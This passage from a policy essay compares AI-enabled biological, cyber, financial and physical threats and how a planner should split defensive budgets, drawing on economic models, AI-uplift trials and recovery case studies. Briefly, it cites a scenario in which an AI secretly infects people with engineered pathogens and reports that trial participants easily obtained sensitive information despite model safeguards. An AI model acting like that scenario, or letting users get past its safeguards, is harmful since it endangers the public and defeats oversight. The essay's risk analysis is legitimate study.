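| X and either Y or Z | 2.6 ÷ 1.875 | 1.39 |
| X, Y and Z | 3.2 ÷ 2.344 | 1.37 |
| Y and Z | 2.2 ÷ 1.5625 | 1.41 |

If society could prevent only one disaster, it should choose X, which would cost 33 percent of consumption to prevent. But preventing Y and Z together would cost only slightly more, 36 percent, and bring a larger benefit. Preventing all three would cost 57 percent. A planner who funded the top-ranked project and then moved down the list would miss the best combination, Y and Z.

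Martin and Pindyck also applied the model to seven real threats: a mega-virus, climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. To include deaths, they treated losing a given share of the population as equivalent to losing at least five times that share of consumption. At η = 2, society should prevent everything except earthquakes and climate catastrophe. At η = 4, it should also prevent climate catastrophe, but no longer bioterrorism or storms. Preventing bioterrorism would still be worth more than it cost if society considered that threat alone.

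Preventing the mega-virus belongs to the best set at both values of η, so the comparison doesn't count against all spending on biological threats. Martin and Pindyck assumed that a mega-virus had a 2 percent yearly chance and an average loss of about 17 percent, while bioterrorism had a 4 percent chance and an average loss of about 3 percent. An engineered virus that spread worldwide would resemble their mega-virus more than their bioterrorism case. They described their estimates as speculative and made them years before AI models could help design pathogens. The exercise supports separating biological threats by the size of the attack before ranking them.

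Martin and Pindyck's later paper, *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2019), estimated that avoiding major pandemics would be worth at least 10 percent of annual consumption. Part of that value came from the risk of economic crises, and the risk of pandemics also made it more valuable to prevent economic losses. If a country leaves itself exposed to pandemics, protecting its banks becomes more important, because a financial crash would hurt more in a population that a pandemic had already made poorer.

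A charity with $100 million can still compare projects one at a time, because the ordinary cost-benefit rule works when projects are small compared with the economy and there aren't too many of them. Buterin's $5 billion for protections against airborne disease would easily count as small. The rule also works in the model when η = 1.

For a government planning its whole budget, the combined cost of many small projects matters even when no single one looks expensive. Martin and Pindyck considered a large number of identical disasters. Society would pay up to 2 percent of consumption to prevent each one, and prevention would cost 1.5 percent. At η = 2, society should prevent only about 17 of them, even if hundreds remain.

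### Why the top domain shouldn't get everything

A planner may have reason to split a budget across domains even when the total is far too small to affect the economy, because each further dollar in a domain usually achieves less than the one before. People tend to use the cheap and effective measures first. In Mueller and Stewart's example, a highway department puts up warning signs at a dangerous curve before it rebuilds the road.

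Their estimate of American counterterrorism spending shows how large the difference might be. They assumed that the measures in place before September 11, together with the public's new alertness, had cut the risk by half. They then generously credited $75 billion a year of additional spending with a further 45 percentage points. Even on that assumption, there would have to be 1,667 otherwise successful attacks a year, each causing $100 million of damage, for the extra spending to pay for itself. A single $5 trillion nuclear attack every thirty years would also be enough. The 50 and 45 percent figures are assumptions rather than measurements, but they separate the effect of defense as a whole from the effect of the latest increase.

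In the invented example, suppose each additional $100 million in a domain prevents half as much loss as the previous $100 million. The benefits, again in billions of dollars a year, fall as follows:

| Spending in the domain | Cyber, all damage | Biology, all damage | Cyber, permanent loss | Biology, permanent loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $100 million | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Second $100 million | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
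| Third $100 million | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.2 |
| Fourth $100 million | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0125 | 0.1 |

With $500 million to spend, a planner who counts all damage should put $300 million into cyber and $200 million into biology. That prevents $5 billion of expected loss a year, compared with about $3.9 billion if all the money went to cyber. A planner who counts only permanent loss should put $400 million into biology and $100 million into cyber. The weight given to permanent loss therefore changes the split, but neither planner puts everything into one domain.

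The general rule is to move money toward the domain with the higher marginal return until the returns are equal. This assumes that attackers don't respond by switching to whichever domain has become easier to attack. The rule applies to society's total spending rather than to each funder separately. If governments and companies have already paid for the best cyber projects, a small charity may do most good by putting its entire budget into biology. Another charity may reasonably do the opposite if a cheap cyber project still needs funding.

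How evenly a planner should spread the money depends on how quickly the cost of reducing each risk rises. Martin and Pindyck found that if the first small reduction costs almost nothing and the last is prohibitively expensive, society should make some effort against every kind of disaster. If each further reduction costs the same proportion of consumption, society should fully prevent some kinds, ignore others, and partly prevent at most one, apart from exact ties. They suggested that costs might follow the second pattern if a dangerous virus could come from either goats or chimpanzees and researchers could work on each source separately.

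Some defensive projects don't fit either pattern because they achieve little until they are complete. A half-built vaccine factory, for example, produces no vaccine. If the factory costs $300 million, giving it $100 million and spreading the rest across other domains may waste the $100 million. The planner should compare the whole factory with the best alternative uses of $300 million, then go back to comparing smaller amounts once the factory is running.

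## Why do most rankings put biology first?

People who put biology first usually argue that a biological attack could kill more people than an attack in any other domain, that defenders would struggle to contain it once it began, and that AI is bringing such an attack within reach of more people. These claims about danger aren't enough to show that biology should get the next dollar, because some of the best evidence that biology is dangerous also suggests that spending on defense there buys little protection.

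### Five asymmetries

Casey Aveggio and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, argued in *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025) that biology currently favors attackers. They compared attackers and defenders in five respects. The table is based on Stephen Turner's summary in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025).

| | Attackers | Defenders | Advantage |
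|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | A pathogen multiplies and spreads by itself after release | Scientists have to develop and test a vaccine before companies can make it and health services can distribute it | Attackers |
| Cost | Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars | Vaccines, stockpiles and response staff cost billions, year after year | Attackers |
| Range of agents | They need only one of more than 1,500 known human pathogens, or an engineered variant | They have to prepare for all of them, everywhere | Attackers |
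| Failure | They can fail and try again | A single missed attack could be catastrophic | Attackers |
| Knowledge and materials | They have to work in secret | They have more money, better facilities and open scientific exchange | Defenders |

Defenders could lose even their one advantage as biotechnology becomes cheaper and AI makes expertise easier to get.

The cost gap matters less than it seems, because a planner should compare the price of a defense with the harm it prevents. A government that spent $10 billion to prevent the $15 trillion pandemic in the earlier example would spend 20,000 times as much as an attacker with a budget of $500,000, but it would prevent harm worth 1,500 times what it spent.

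The range of agents is a serious problem for vaccines and drugs, which usually work against one pathogen or a few related ones, but a much smaller problem for air filters, which remove a virus whether or not anyone has identified it. The comparison of failures is also too simple, because a secret group can't keep failing indefinitely when each attempt may infect its members or attract the police. Defenders can also survive a partial failure, such as an outbreak stopped after 200 cases.

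Speed is the best-supported asymmetry. If cases double every three days and a response takes a month to organize, cases will have grown about a thousandfold by the time it starts.

### Why Amodei fears biology more than cyber

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei gives two reasons for concentrating on biology. He argues that cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people, and certainly would not kill on the scale of a biological attack. He also thinks they may be easier to defend against, and sees at least some hope that defenders could keep up with AI-assisted attackers if they invest properly.

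Amodei has lower expectations of biological defense. Pathogens spread by themselves, while defenders have to organize detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people. Unless they respond extremely quickly, much of the damage will already have happened. He thinks new technology could shift the balance toward defenders, but that until then the main protection will be preventing attacks.

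His hope for cyber has some support in theory. The simple models in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* suggest that when both sides invest more in finding software flaws, attackers benefit at first and defenders benefit later. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side has the same chance of finding any one of them. Attackers can use the flaws they find and defenders miss. If both sides find 10 percent of the flaws, attackers can use about 9. If both find half, attackers benefit from the extra effort, because they can now use about 25. But if both find 99 percent, attackers can use only about one. Wiblin pointed out that defenders in biology can't patch human bodies in the same way.

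Deaths are permanent, so the number of deaths supports putting biology first under the irreversibility rule. Tractability can favor cyber instead. If defense works better in cyber, that is a reason to fear biology more, but also to spend the next dollar on cyber. In the allocation formula, poor defenses can mean a high p but a low r.

Amodei compared dangers rather than budgets, and he put biology first only among the ways people could use AI to cause destruction. In the same essay, he wrote that we should probably worry substantially more about someone using AI to seize power.

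### How much does AI help would-be attackers?

Amodei argues that people who want to kill strangers at random usually lack the skill and discipline to release a plague, while those with the skill probably have a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose. AI could change this by guiding an unskilled person through each step. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 showed AI perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas.

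AI helps novices a lot with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little or no experience of complex experiments eight sets of problems related to biosecurity. Some could use large language models (LLMs), the technology behind AI chatbots, while others had only the internet. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Participants with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts who had no AI on three of the four problem sets with expert scores.

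The samples were small. Ten people without scientific backgrounds did the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between working with and without AI, and 47 people with technical backgrounds did the programming tasks. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the participants weren't getting all they could from the AI. About 90 percent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

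An AI model's test scores can be a poor guide to how much it helps people do laboratory work. The AI evaluator METR (2026) reports that by early 2025, one of OpenAI's models had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But in a laboratory trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025, AI made much less difference than that result might suggest.

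*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to work with the internet alone or with the internet and leading AI models whose safety filters were off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together modeled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

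The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results from all five tasks after the trial, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so a doubling is possible but a tripling is unlikely. People with AI also tended to get further through the work, even when they didn't finish.

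One explanation for the weak result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire only by practice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) offers another, based on the participants' AI conversations and notebooks. One task required people to choose the right materials and method, which they could do on a computer, before starting the work by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct materials. But many of them had also requested wrong ones and used those, so only 29 used a combination that could have worked. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate for the work by hand may have been as high as 41 percent, rather than the 21 percent that the original count implies.

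So bad advice from the AI caused some of the failures that looked like clumsiness. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most, and expect that new trials could find a larger effect. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) also warned in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* against relying on inexperience for security, because the simplest ways to misuse biology need only basic laboratory skills.

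The AI companies' own assessments suggest that newer models could give attackers more help. Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5.1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It thought, with some uncertainty, that the model still couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic had already written that the earlier Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. However, not every release brings the same amount of progress. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) described OpenAI's November model as highly capable in biology, but with mixed changes from earlier models rather than a clear leap.

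Experts may be a greater concern than novices because they can recognize bad advice and already know how to do the work. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes AI agents that can carry out some biological design work by themselves, which could let experts test many more designs. In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases of scientists using its Claude models for risky biology research, according to *Anthropic report* by the physician Céline Gounder (2026). Governments may also be a threat. In a post about its biology safeguards, Anthropic cited a 2026 American intelligence assessment that several states probably have active programs to develop biological and chemical weapons.

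Estimating the probability of an attack from any of this requires a judgment about what people will do with the help. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 forecasters with strong track records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists how likely it was that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks.

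The median answer was 0.3 percent, but a quarter were 0.005 percent or lower and a quarter were 1 percent or higher. Most of the group had expected AI to help much more in the Active Site trial than it did. After they learned the results, the median fell to 0.2 percent. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a later trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, their median forecast rose only to 0.7 percent. These forecasters evidently think a novice would need more than laboratory skill to cause a pandemic.

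### Rare attacks and societies that recovered

Biological attacks have rarely killed large numbers of people. Amodei's examples of skilled attackers include Bruce Ivins, a biodefense researcher who appears to have been behind the 2001 American anthrax attacks, and Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that killed 14 people with a nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. None of the attackers he named used a contagious disease.

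How reassuring this is depends on why it happened. The past is a poor guide if attackers wanted to start epidemics but didn't know how, since AI can teach them, but AI changes much less if hardly anyone wanted to. Amodei regards this gap between ability and motive as the best objection to his view. A contagious weapon is hard to aim at particular victims and may infect the person who releases it. Making one could also take months, which is more patience than most disturbed people have. But he considers this weak protection, because some terrorists do plan patiently, as the September 11 hijackers did, and a single successful attack might kill millions.

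Deaths from a pandemic are permanent even if society recovers, as societies have from every pandemic so far, including the Black Death. That record of recovery is another objection to putting biology first, but past pandemics may understate what an attacker could do. An attacker could release a pathogen in many cities at once, whereas a natural disease usually starts in one place.

### Could cleaner air and fast testing stop an epidemic?

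In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin challenged the assumption that biology is so hard to defend. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, includes an ending in which an AI secretly infects almost everyone with engineered pathogens and then triggers them. Buterin thought that defenders with advanced technology could make such a clean victory unlikely. He suggested three measures, with a rough guess at what each could do:

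- Air filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light would cut transmission to a quarter.
- Tests that tell people within hours that they are infected would cut it to a third, because they would know to isolate.
- Treatments that strengthen the immune defenses of the lungs and airways would cut it to two-thirds.

If the effects multiply, transmission falls by a factor of 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18. Buterin gave a range of perhaps 10 to 20, which he thought would be enough to stop even measles.

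Epidemiologists measure contagiousness with the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak grows if the number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. For measles, it is often around 15. An 18-fold cut would lower it to 0.83, so the outbreak would die out. A tenfold cut, the low end of Buterin's range, would leave it at 1.5, and the disease would keep spreading.

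The calculation also assumes that the measures reach all transmission. Suppose each one reaches only half, independently of the other two. Clean air then leaves 62.5 percent of transmission (the half it misses, plus a quarter of the rest), testing leaves 66.7 percent, and stronger immunity leaves 83.3 percent. Together they leave about 35 percent, a 2.9-fold cut rather than an 18-fold one, and the reproduction number falls from 15 to 5.2.

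The table repeats the calculation for other levels of reach, and for a less contagious disease with a reproduction number of 3, roughly that of the original strain of Covid. It also gives the share of people who would eventually catch the disease. In the simplest epidemic model, that share, z, satisfies z = 1 − e^(−Rz), where R is the reproduction number. The model assumes that everyone mixes evenly and that nobody gets a vaccine or changes their behavior.

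| Reach of each measure | R, starting from 15 | Share who catch it | R, starting from 3 | Share who catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | Nearly 100% | 3 | 94% |
| 50% | 5.2 | 99% | 1.04 | 8% |
| 90% | 1.4 | 48% | 0.27 | Close to 0 |
| 100% | 0.83 | Close to 0 | 0.17 | Close to 0 |

Half the reach brings most of the benefit against the less contagious disease, but it hardly changes how many people eventually get sick from the measles-like one. To stop that disease from spreading, each measure would have to reach about 97 percent of transmission. The return on spending could therefore rise as coverage grows, instead of falling as it usually does. A funder who can pay for only half of the job may achieve a great deal or almost nothing, depending on the pathogen.

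Slowing an epidemic has some value even if it doesn't stop it. After five rounds of transmission, one case becomes about 760,000 if the reproduction number is 15, but about 3,800 if it is 5.2. Slower spread would give people more time to develop a vaccine, which is the main thing Amodei expects them to lack.

Uneven coverage would weaken the protection. If all three measures covered the same half of all transmission, the combined cut would be only 1.9-fold and the reproduction number would stay near 8. This is a realistic worry because rich countries would probably install all three first.

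Buterin called his arguments speculative and accepted that a full biological war waged by an AI would still be extremely dangerous. His defenses depend on local control of physical security, computer systems that the attacker can't disable, and a public willing to defend itself. He set aside mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules. Scientists warned in 2024 that such organisms might escape the natural processes that keep other life in check.

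Even with these limits, Buterin's argument weakens the claim that biology can't be defended. Amodei's pessimism is mostly about responding after an attack, whereas filters and ultraviolet lamps would already be running when it began. Amodei also supports research on air purification. But nobody has shown that the three measures would have the effects Buterin guessed, or how much it would cost to install them almost everywhere.

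### Biology on the three measures

Biology has a high permanent share because deaths usually make up most of the damage from a severe pandemic. In the earlier example, between 80 and 96 percent of the damage was permanent, depending on the dollar value assigned to a life.

Biology looks mildest when judged by recovery time. After a pandemic, trade, schools and hospitals can return to an agreed level within a few years, and roads, power stations and factories are still standing. Recovery could be much slower if so many people died that too few were left to run them, but no modern pandemic has come close to that.

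The case for biology therefore rests mainly on its worst plausible loss. Parry and colleagues' median forecaster put the annual risk at 0.2 percent for 2028. If it stayed at that level, the chance over ten years would be about 2 percent, twenty times the one-in-a-thousand cutoff suggested earlier. An outbreak on the scale of 100,000 deaths would then count as plausible even if accidents made up half the risk. At 0.005 percent a year, the ten-year chance would be 0.05 percent, and the same outbreak would fall below the cutoff.

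On the median forecast, a much deadlier outbreak also clears the cutoff if at least one in twenty of these outbreaks would become that deadly, or one in ten if half of them were accidents. An outbreak that kills ten million people probably meets that test, since a disease that has already killed 100,000 is hard to contain. Human extinction probably doesn't, although *The Precipice* puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at one in thirty over a century, or about 0.3 percent per decade, which would clear the cutoff. At the forecast rate of 0.2 percent a year, the chance of at least one outbreak on the forecasters' scale in a century is only about 18 percent. Both estimates can be right only if nearly one in five centuries with such an outbreak would end in existential catastrophe, which is hard to believe unless the danger grows considerably after 2028.

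## How much can be restored after cyber, financial and physical attacks?

People who prioritize biodefense usually treat cyber, financial and physical attacks as recoverable. Past incidents are the best test of that view. Some of the most useful were accidents, because technicians repair a crashed computer in much the same way whether an attacker or a faulty update crashed it. Past incidents are a better guide to how long recovery takes and how much of the harm is permanent than to the worst plausible loss.

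### Cyber attacks and the last clean backup

In June 2017, Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a program that scrambled the contents of Windows computers around the world. It first spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It displayed a ransom demand, but the attackers had no way to unlock the files, even for victims who paid. The White House later estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion.

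The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. Its chairman said this took ten days, and that employees working largely by hand kept shipping volumes at about 80 percent of normal during that time. Some employees continued rebuilding software for nearly two months. Maersk estimated its loss at $250 million to $300 million. It never recovered files that employees had stored only on their own PCs.

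Maersk was also lucky. It had backups of most of its servers, but not of its domain controllers, the machines that record who may log in to what. It had about 150, each holding a copy of the same data so that any one could replace another, but nobody had planned for losing all of them at once. One survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken it offline before NotPetya arrived, and employees flew its data to England.

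KNP, a 158-year-old British trucking group, had no surviving copy of its data after criminals encrypted it and destroyed the backups in 2023. The company was already struggling in a weak market. It collapsed within about three months, and roughly 700 people lost their jobs.

The July 2024 outage is a cleaner measure of how long repair takes. CrowdStrike, a security software company, sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that didn't help machines that had crashed and couldn't restart. Technicians had to delete the faulty file from many of them by hand. CrowdStrike reported that about 97 percent of the computers running its software were back online within a week, and about 99 percent after ten days. Parametrix, a firm that models cyber losses for insurers, estimated that the outage cost the 500 largest American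 companies $5.4 billion, not counting Microsoft.

Conditions for recovery were close to ideal because the data was intact, the cause was known within hours, and no attacker was breaking machines again as technicians fixed them. The damage from a deliberate attack on the same number of computers would probably take longer to repair.

A much smaller attack did more lasting harm to people's health. On June 3, 2024, criminals encrypted the computers of Synnovis, which runs blood tests for hospitals and family doctors in southeast London. The attack disrupted care for months. Emergency departments stayed open, according to NHS England's *Synnovis Ransomware Cyber-Attack*, but hospitals had to cancel appointments and operations because so many treatments depend on blood tests. The Independent's *Cyber attack on hospitals ‘contributed to patient death’* (2025) reports that two hospital trusts canceled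 more than 10,000 appointments. Digital Watch's *NHS patient death linked to cyber attack delays* also reports 1,100 delayed cancer treatments and more than 1,000 postponed operations.

One patient died unexpectedly during the attack. King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust investigated and found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack. Claims Journal (2025) called this the first known case of health officials publicly confirming that a cyberattack had caused or contributed to a death.

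The attack wasn't the only cause of that death, so it would be wrong to blame the hackers for the whole loss. But one confirmed death is a poor estimate of the total. If a cancer treatment starts six weeks late and the patient dies two years later, an investigation is unlikely to establish whether the delay mattered. Delayed cancer treatment may have caused more permanent harm than the death that made the news.

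Synnovis estimated its own costs at about £33 million, a tiny fraction of the losses from the CrowdStrike outage. The financial losses from a cyber attack are therefore a bad guide to how much of the harm is permanent. It matters more whether patients depend on the failed computers for treatment.

Stolen secrets are the main harm from cyberattacks that can't be undone. The gang behind the Synnovis attack reportedly published the stolen data after demanding $50 million (TechRadar, *Ransomware disruptions contributed to a patient death, NHS finds*). Lohn (2025) cautions in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that calling cyber effects small and reversible may undervalue the information attackers collect over time.

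### When a payment becomes final

How easily a financial loss can be reversed depends on settlement, the step at which money or ownership changes hands. Money is mostly a set of records, which people can correct, but once settlement is final, the payer can't simply cancel the transfer, even after proving it was a mistake or fraud. They need the recipient's cooperation, a court order, or someone with the power to freeze the money.

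On May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and rebounded within about half an hour. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9 percent, and shares in a few large companies briefly sold for a cent. After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent above or below those at 2:40 p.m., just before the worst of the crash.

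At the time, American share trades took three business days to settle, so the exchanges could cancel them before any shares or money had changed hands. For the cancelled trades, recovery took an evening and almost none of the loss was permanent. But someone who had sold at 59 percent below the earlier price got nothing back, because the cutoff for cancellation was 60 percent. The exchanges chose that cutoff, and therefore whose losses to reverse, after the event.

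The thieves who robbed Bangladesh's central bank in February 2016 took advantage of payments being final. They broke into the bank's computers and sent the Federal Reserve Bank of New York 35 instructions to pay out a total of nearly $1 billion from Bangladesh's account. The New York Fed carried out five of them, worth $101 million. Bangladesh got back the roughly $20 million that went to Sri Lanka, where a misspelled name in the payment aroused suspicion.

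The other $81 million reached a bank in Manila shortly before a public holiday. By the time that bank acted on Bangladesh's requests to stop the payments, most of the money was gone. Much of it went through casinos, which Philippine money-laundering law didn't then cover. Bangladesh recovered about $15 million later that year, which left $66 million, or about 65 percent of the $101 million, still missing. It has pursued the rest in court.

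Thieves stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, on October 29, 2026. It is widely considered the largest cryptocurrency theft in history, and the FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group, as ABC News reported in *US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency stolen from Binance* (2026). How much of the money could be frozen depended on which currencies the thieves held.

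Some of the stolen funds were in stablecoins, tokens that a company issues and promises to exchange for ordinary money, usually dollars. The issuer can freeze stolen tokens so that they can't be moved. Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) reports that one issuer, Tether, froze stolen tokens 37 minutes after they arrived on the Ethereum network, and that another, Circle, blocked $823 million before the thieves could convert any of it. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer, so nobody can block them in the same way. The day after the theft, IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets* (2026) put the amount stolen in those two currencies at about $2.4 billion.

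Thieves can also exchange assets that have an issuer for ones that don't. By November 7, the thieves had turned about $175 million of the stolen assets into bitcoin, according to EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026). There can therefore be very little time to freeze stolen assets, as in Manila.

Binance told CBS News, for *How hard is it to recover the $6.3 billion hackers stole* (2026), that it had begun recovering assets within a day. Three weeks later, it still hadn't confirmed how much had come back. Elliptic, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, valued the theft at $6.43 billion, slightly above Binance's own figure. It counted $2.85 billion as frozen or seized and another $2.35 billion as still sitting in addresses linked to the theft. The permanent share of Binance's loss depends on what happens to those two sums:

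| What Binance eventually gets back | Permanent loss | Permanent share |
|---|---|---|
| Only the $32 million that one independent investigator counted as recovered | $6.40 billion | 99.5% |
| Everything frozen or seized by November 20 | $3.58 billion | 56% |
| That, plus everything still in known addresses | $1.23 billion | 19% |

The last row is optimistic, because the thieves control those addresses and had begun to empty some of them. Even the frozen money may take a long time to return. In the United States, prosecutors usually ask a judge to decide who has a legitimate claim to it.

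Recovery took about two weeks for Binance's customers. By November 13, Binance had replaced all the affected assets with its own money and its insurance funds, so the customers' permanent loss was close to zero, although the company's may be billions of dollars.

Mt. Gox, a Japanese exchange, collapsed in 2014 after losing bitcoin then worth about $450 million, and most of its customers waited about ten years for their first repayments in cryptocurrency. Binance replaced about fourteen times as much in two weeks. Nobody could cancel the payments in either theft, but only Binance had enough money to cover its customers' losses.

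For society as a whole, a bitcoin theft moves wealth without destroying it, but it matters who ends up with that wealth. ABC News notes that American officials have repeatedly accused North Korea of using such thefts to pay for its weapons program. The most permanent harm from a financial attack might therefore come from what the attackers buy with the stolen money.

Making every payment reversible would create other problems, because a shop that hands over goods needs to know that the customer's payment won't be reversed a week later. Banks faced a similar problem in 1974, when German regulators closed Herstatt Bank after it had received German marks but before it had paid the dollars it owed in return. If banks could reverse payments long afterward, one bank's failure could undo thousands of transfers that other banks had already relied on.

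Anyone who can freeze stolen money can also freeze the money of people who have done nothing wrong. Binance looked to two other companies for help while the thieves were still moving its money, and *Behind Binance Hack, a Reckoning Over Who Controls Crypto* (Weeks and Kharif, 2026) treats the theft as raising the question of who controls crypto. Britain has tried reimbursement instead. Since October 2024, its banks have had to repay most customers whom fraudsters trick into sending a domestic transfer, up to £85,000. The payment stays final, but the banks bear the loss.

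Victims can be reimbursed only if somebody can afford to pay them. In a banking crisis, the institutions that would normally absorb losses are in trouble themselves, and the damage spreads to people who never dealt with them. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated that the crisis of 2007 to 2009 cost the United States $6 trillion to $14 trillion in lost output. At the illustrative value of $10 million per life used earlier, that is equivalent to 600,000 to 1.4 million deaths.

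Bad loans caused that crisis, and no attacker has caused one like it. Central banks can also lend to a bank that is sound but temporarily unable to pay, which should contain the damage from many attacks. The Dallas estimate shows how much a financial collapse could cost, but not how likely an attack is to cause one.

### Restarting a grid and rebuilding one

On April 28, 2025, almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost electricity within seconds. Investigators traced the blackout to rising voltage that made power plants disconnect one after another, and found no sign of a cyberattack. Engineers restarted the grid using hydroelectric plants that can start without outside power, together with electricity from France and Morocco. Portugal's transmission network was running again soon after midnight and Spain's by about 4 a.m., less than 16 hours after the failure.

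Spain's main employers' federation estimated the cost of the blackout at €1.6 billion. News reports linked the blackout to at least seven deaths in Spain, including three members of a family who apparently died from generator fumes. Shops and factories could make up some of the lost business later.

Recovery was fast because the equipment had survived. The plants had disconnected to prevent damage, so engineers needed to restart the grid rather than rebuild it. The same was true after hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015. Workers drove to the substations, switched the equipment back on by hand, and restored power within about six hours.

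Much of Puerto Rico's grid needed rebuilding after Hurricane Maria knocked it down in September 2017, and the last customers waited about eleven months for electricity. Researchers at George Washington University estimated that 2,975 more people died by the following February than would normally have been expected. Nobody knows how many of them would have lived if the power had stayed on, since the storm also blocked roads, damaged homes and cut off clean water. But many households reported that relatives couldn't get medical care or run equipment they depended on.

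An attacker could choose parts that are harder to replace than the poles and wires Maria brought down. Large power transformers, which change the voltage of electricity so it can travel long distances, can weigh hundreds of tons, and manufacturers usually build them to order for a particular site. In 2024, the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the American president, reported that the average wait for a transformer had risen from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks. For large ones, the wait ranged from 80 to 210 weeks. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait in mid-2025 at 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the type that connects power stations to the grid.

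These are waiting times for ordinary orders. After an attack, manufacturers could fill the victims' orders first, and utilities could share spares or install a transformer that wasn't a perfect match. These measures would probably shorten the delay if only a few sites were hit, but they would help much less if many utilities needed transformers at once.

Two attacks on the power grid in the United States show how much the outcome depends on the target. In 2013, gunmen damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation in California. Repairs took 27 days and cost about $15 million, but operators rerouted electricity and avoided a major blackout. In December 2022, someone shot at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, and about 45,000 customers lost power, some for four days. An 87-year-old woman who relied on an oxygen machine died, and the state medical examiner ruled her death a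 homicide.

Estimates for a coordinated attack are much worse, but much less certain. In 2014, *The Wall Street Journal* reported an analysis by American energy regulators suggesting that destroying nine well-chosen substations on a hot day could black out the whole country. According to an internal memo, the grid might be down for at least 18 months if attackers also destroyed a transformer manufacturer. People in the industry disputed this, and such models are hard to check because no country the size of the United States has lost its entire grid. In 2018, the advisory council concluded that an outage lasting weeks or months would overwhelm existing national plans and resources.

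Russia's campaign against Ukraine's power grid is the closest real test of how a country copes with sustained attack. Between March and May 2024, missiles and drones destroyed or damaged about 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, roughly half of Ukraine's peak demand the previous winter. Ukraine kept the grid running by importing electricity, rationing it, and collecting spare equipment from other countries. This is evidence that a determined society can adapt to repeated destruction, although Ukraine also had neighbors with intact grids and factories.

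Of all physical attacks, nuclear attacks can cause the least reversible harm. Hiroshima regained its prewar population by the late 1950s, but a large nuclear war might leave too few people to rebuild. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine, because soot would block sunlight and ruin harvests.

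Even the lesser danger of a single nuclear attack would probably exceed a cutoff of a one-in-a-thousand chance over ten years. When the American senator Richard Lugar surveyed security experts in 2005, their average estimate of the chance of a nuclear attack within a decade was 29 percent. No attack came, and the experts may have been far too pessimistic, but even a figure a hundred times lower would exceed the cutoff. A planner might consider nuclear war irrelevant to a budget for AI-enabled attacks because AI doesn't do much to make warheads easier to get, but the harm would be just as hard to recover from.

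### What has to run out first

People recover from attacks by using what they set aside beforehand, such as backups, cash reserves, generator fuel and spare transformers. Harm often becomes permanent when one of these runs out. An attack that is a nuisance in one place can therefore be catastrophic in another that has less in reserve.

A blackout can cause irreversible harm to some people long before others. A home oxygen machine without a battery stops immediately, which is why a four-day outage could kill someone in Moore County while the local hospital still had power. Many cell towers have only a few hours of battery power, and after that people may be unable to call an ambulance. American accreditors expect hospitals to plan for 96 hours without outside help but don't require them to store 96 hours of fuel.

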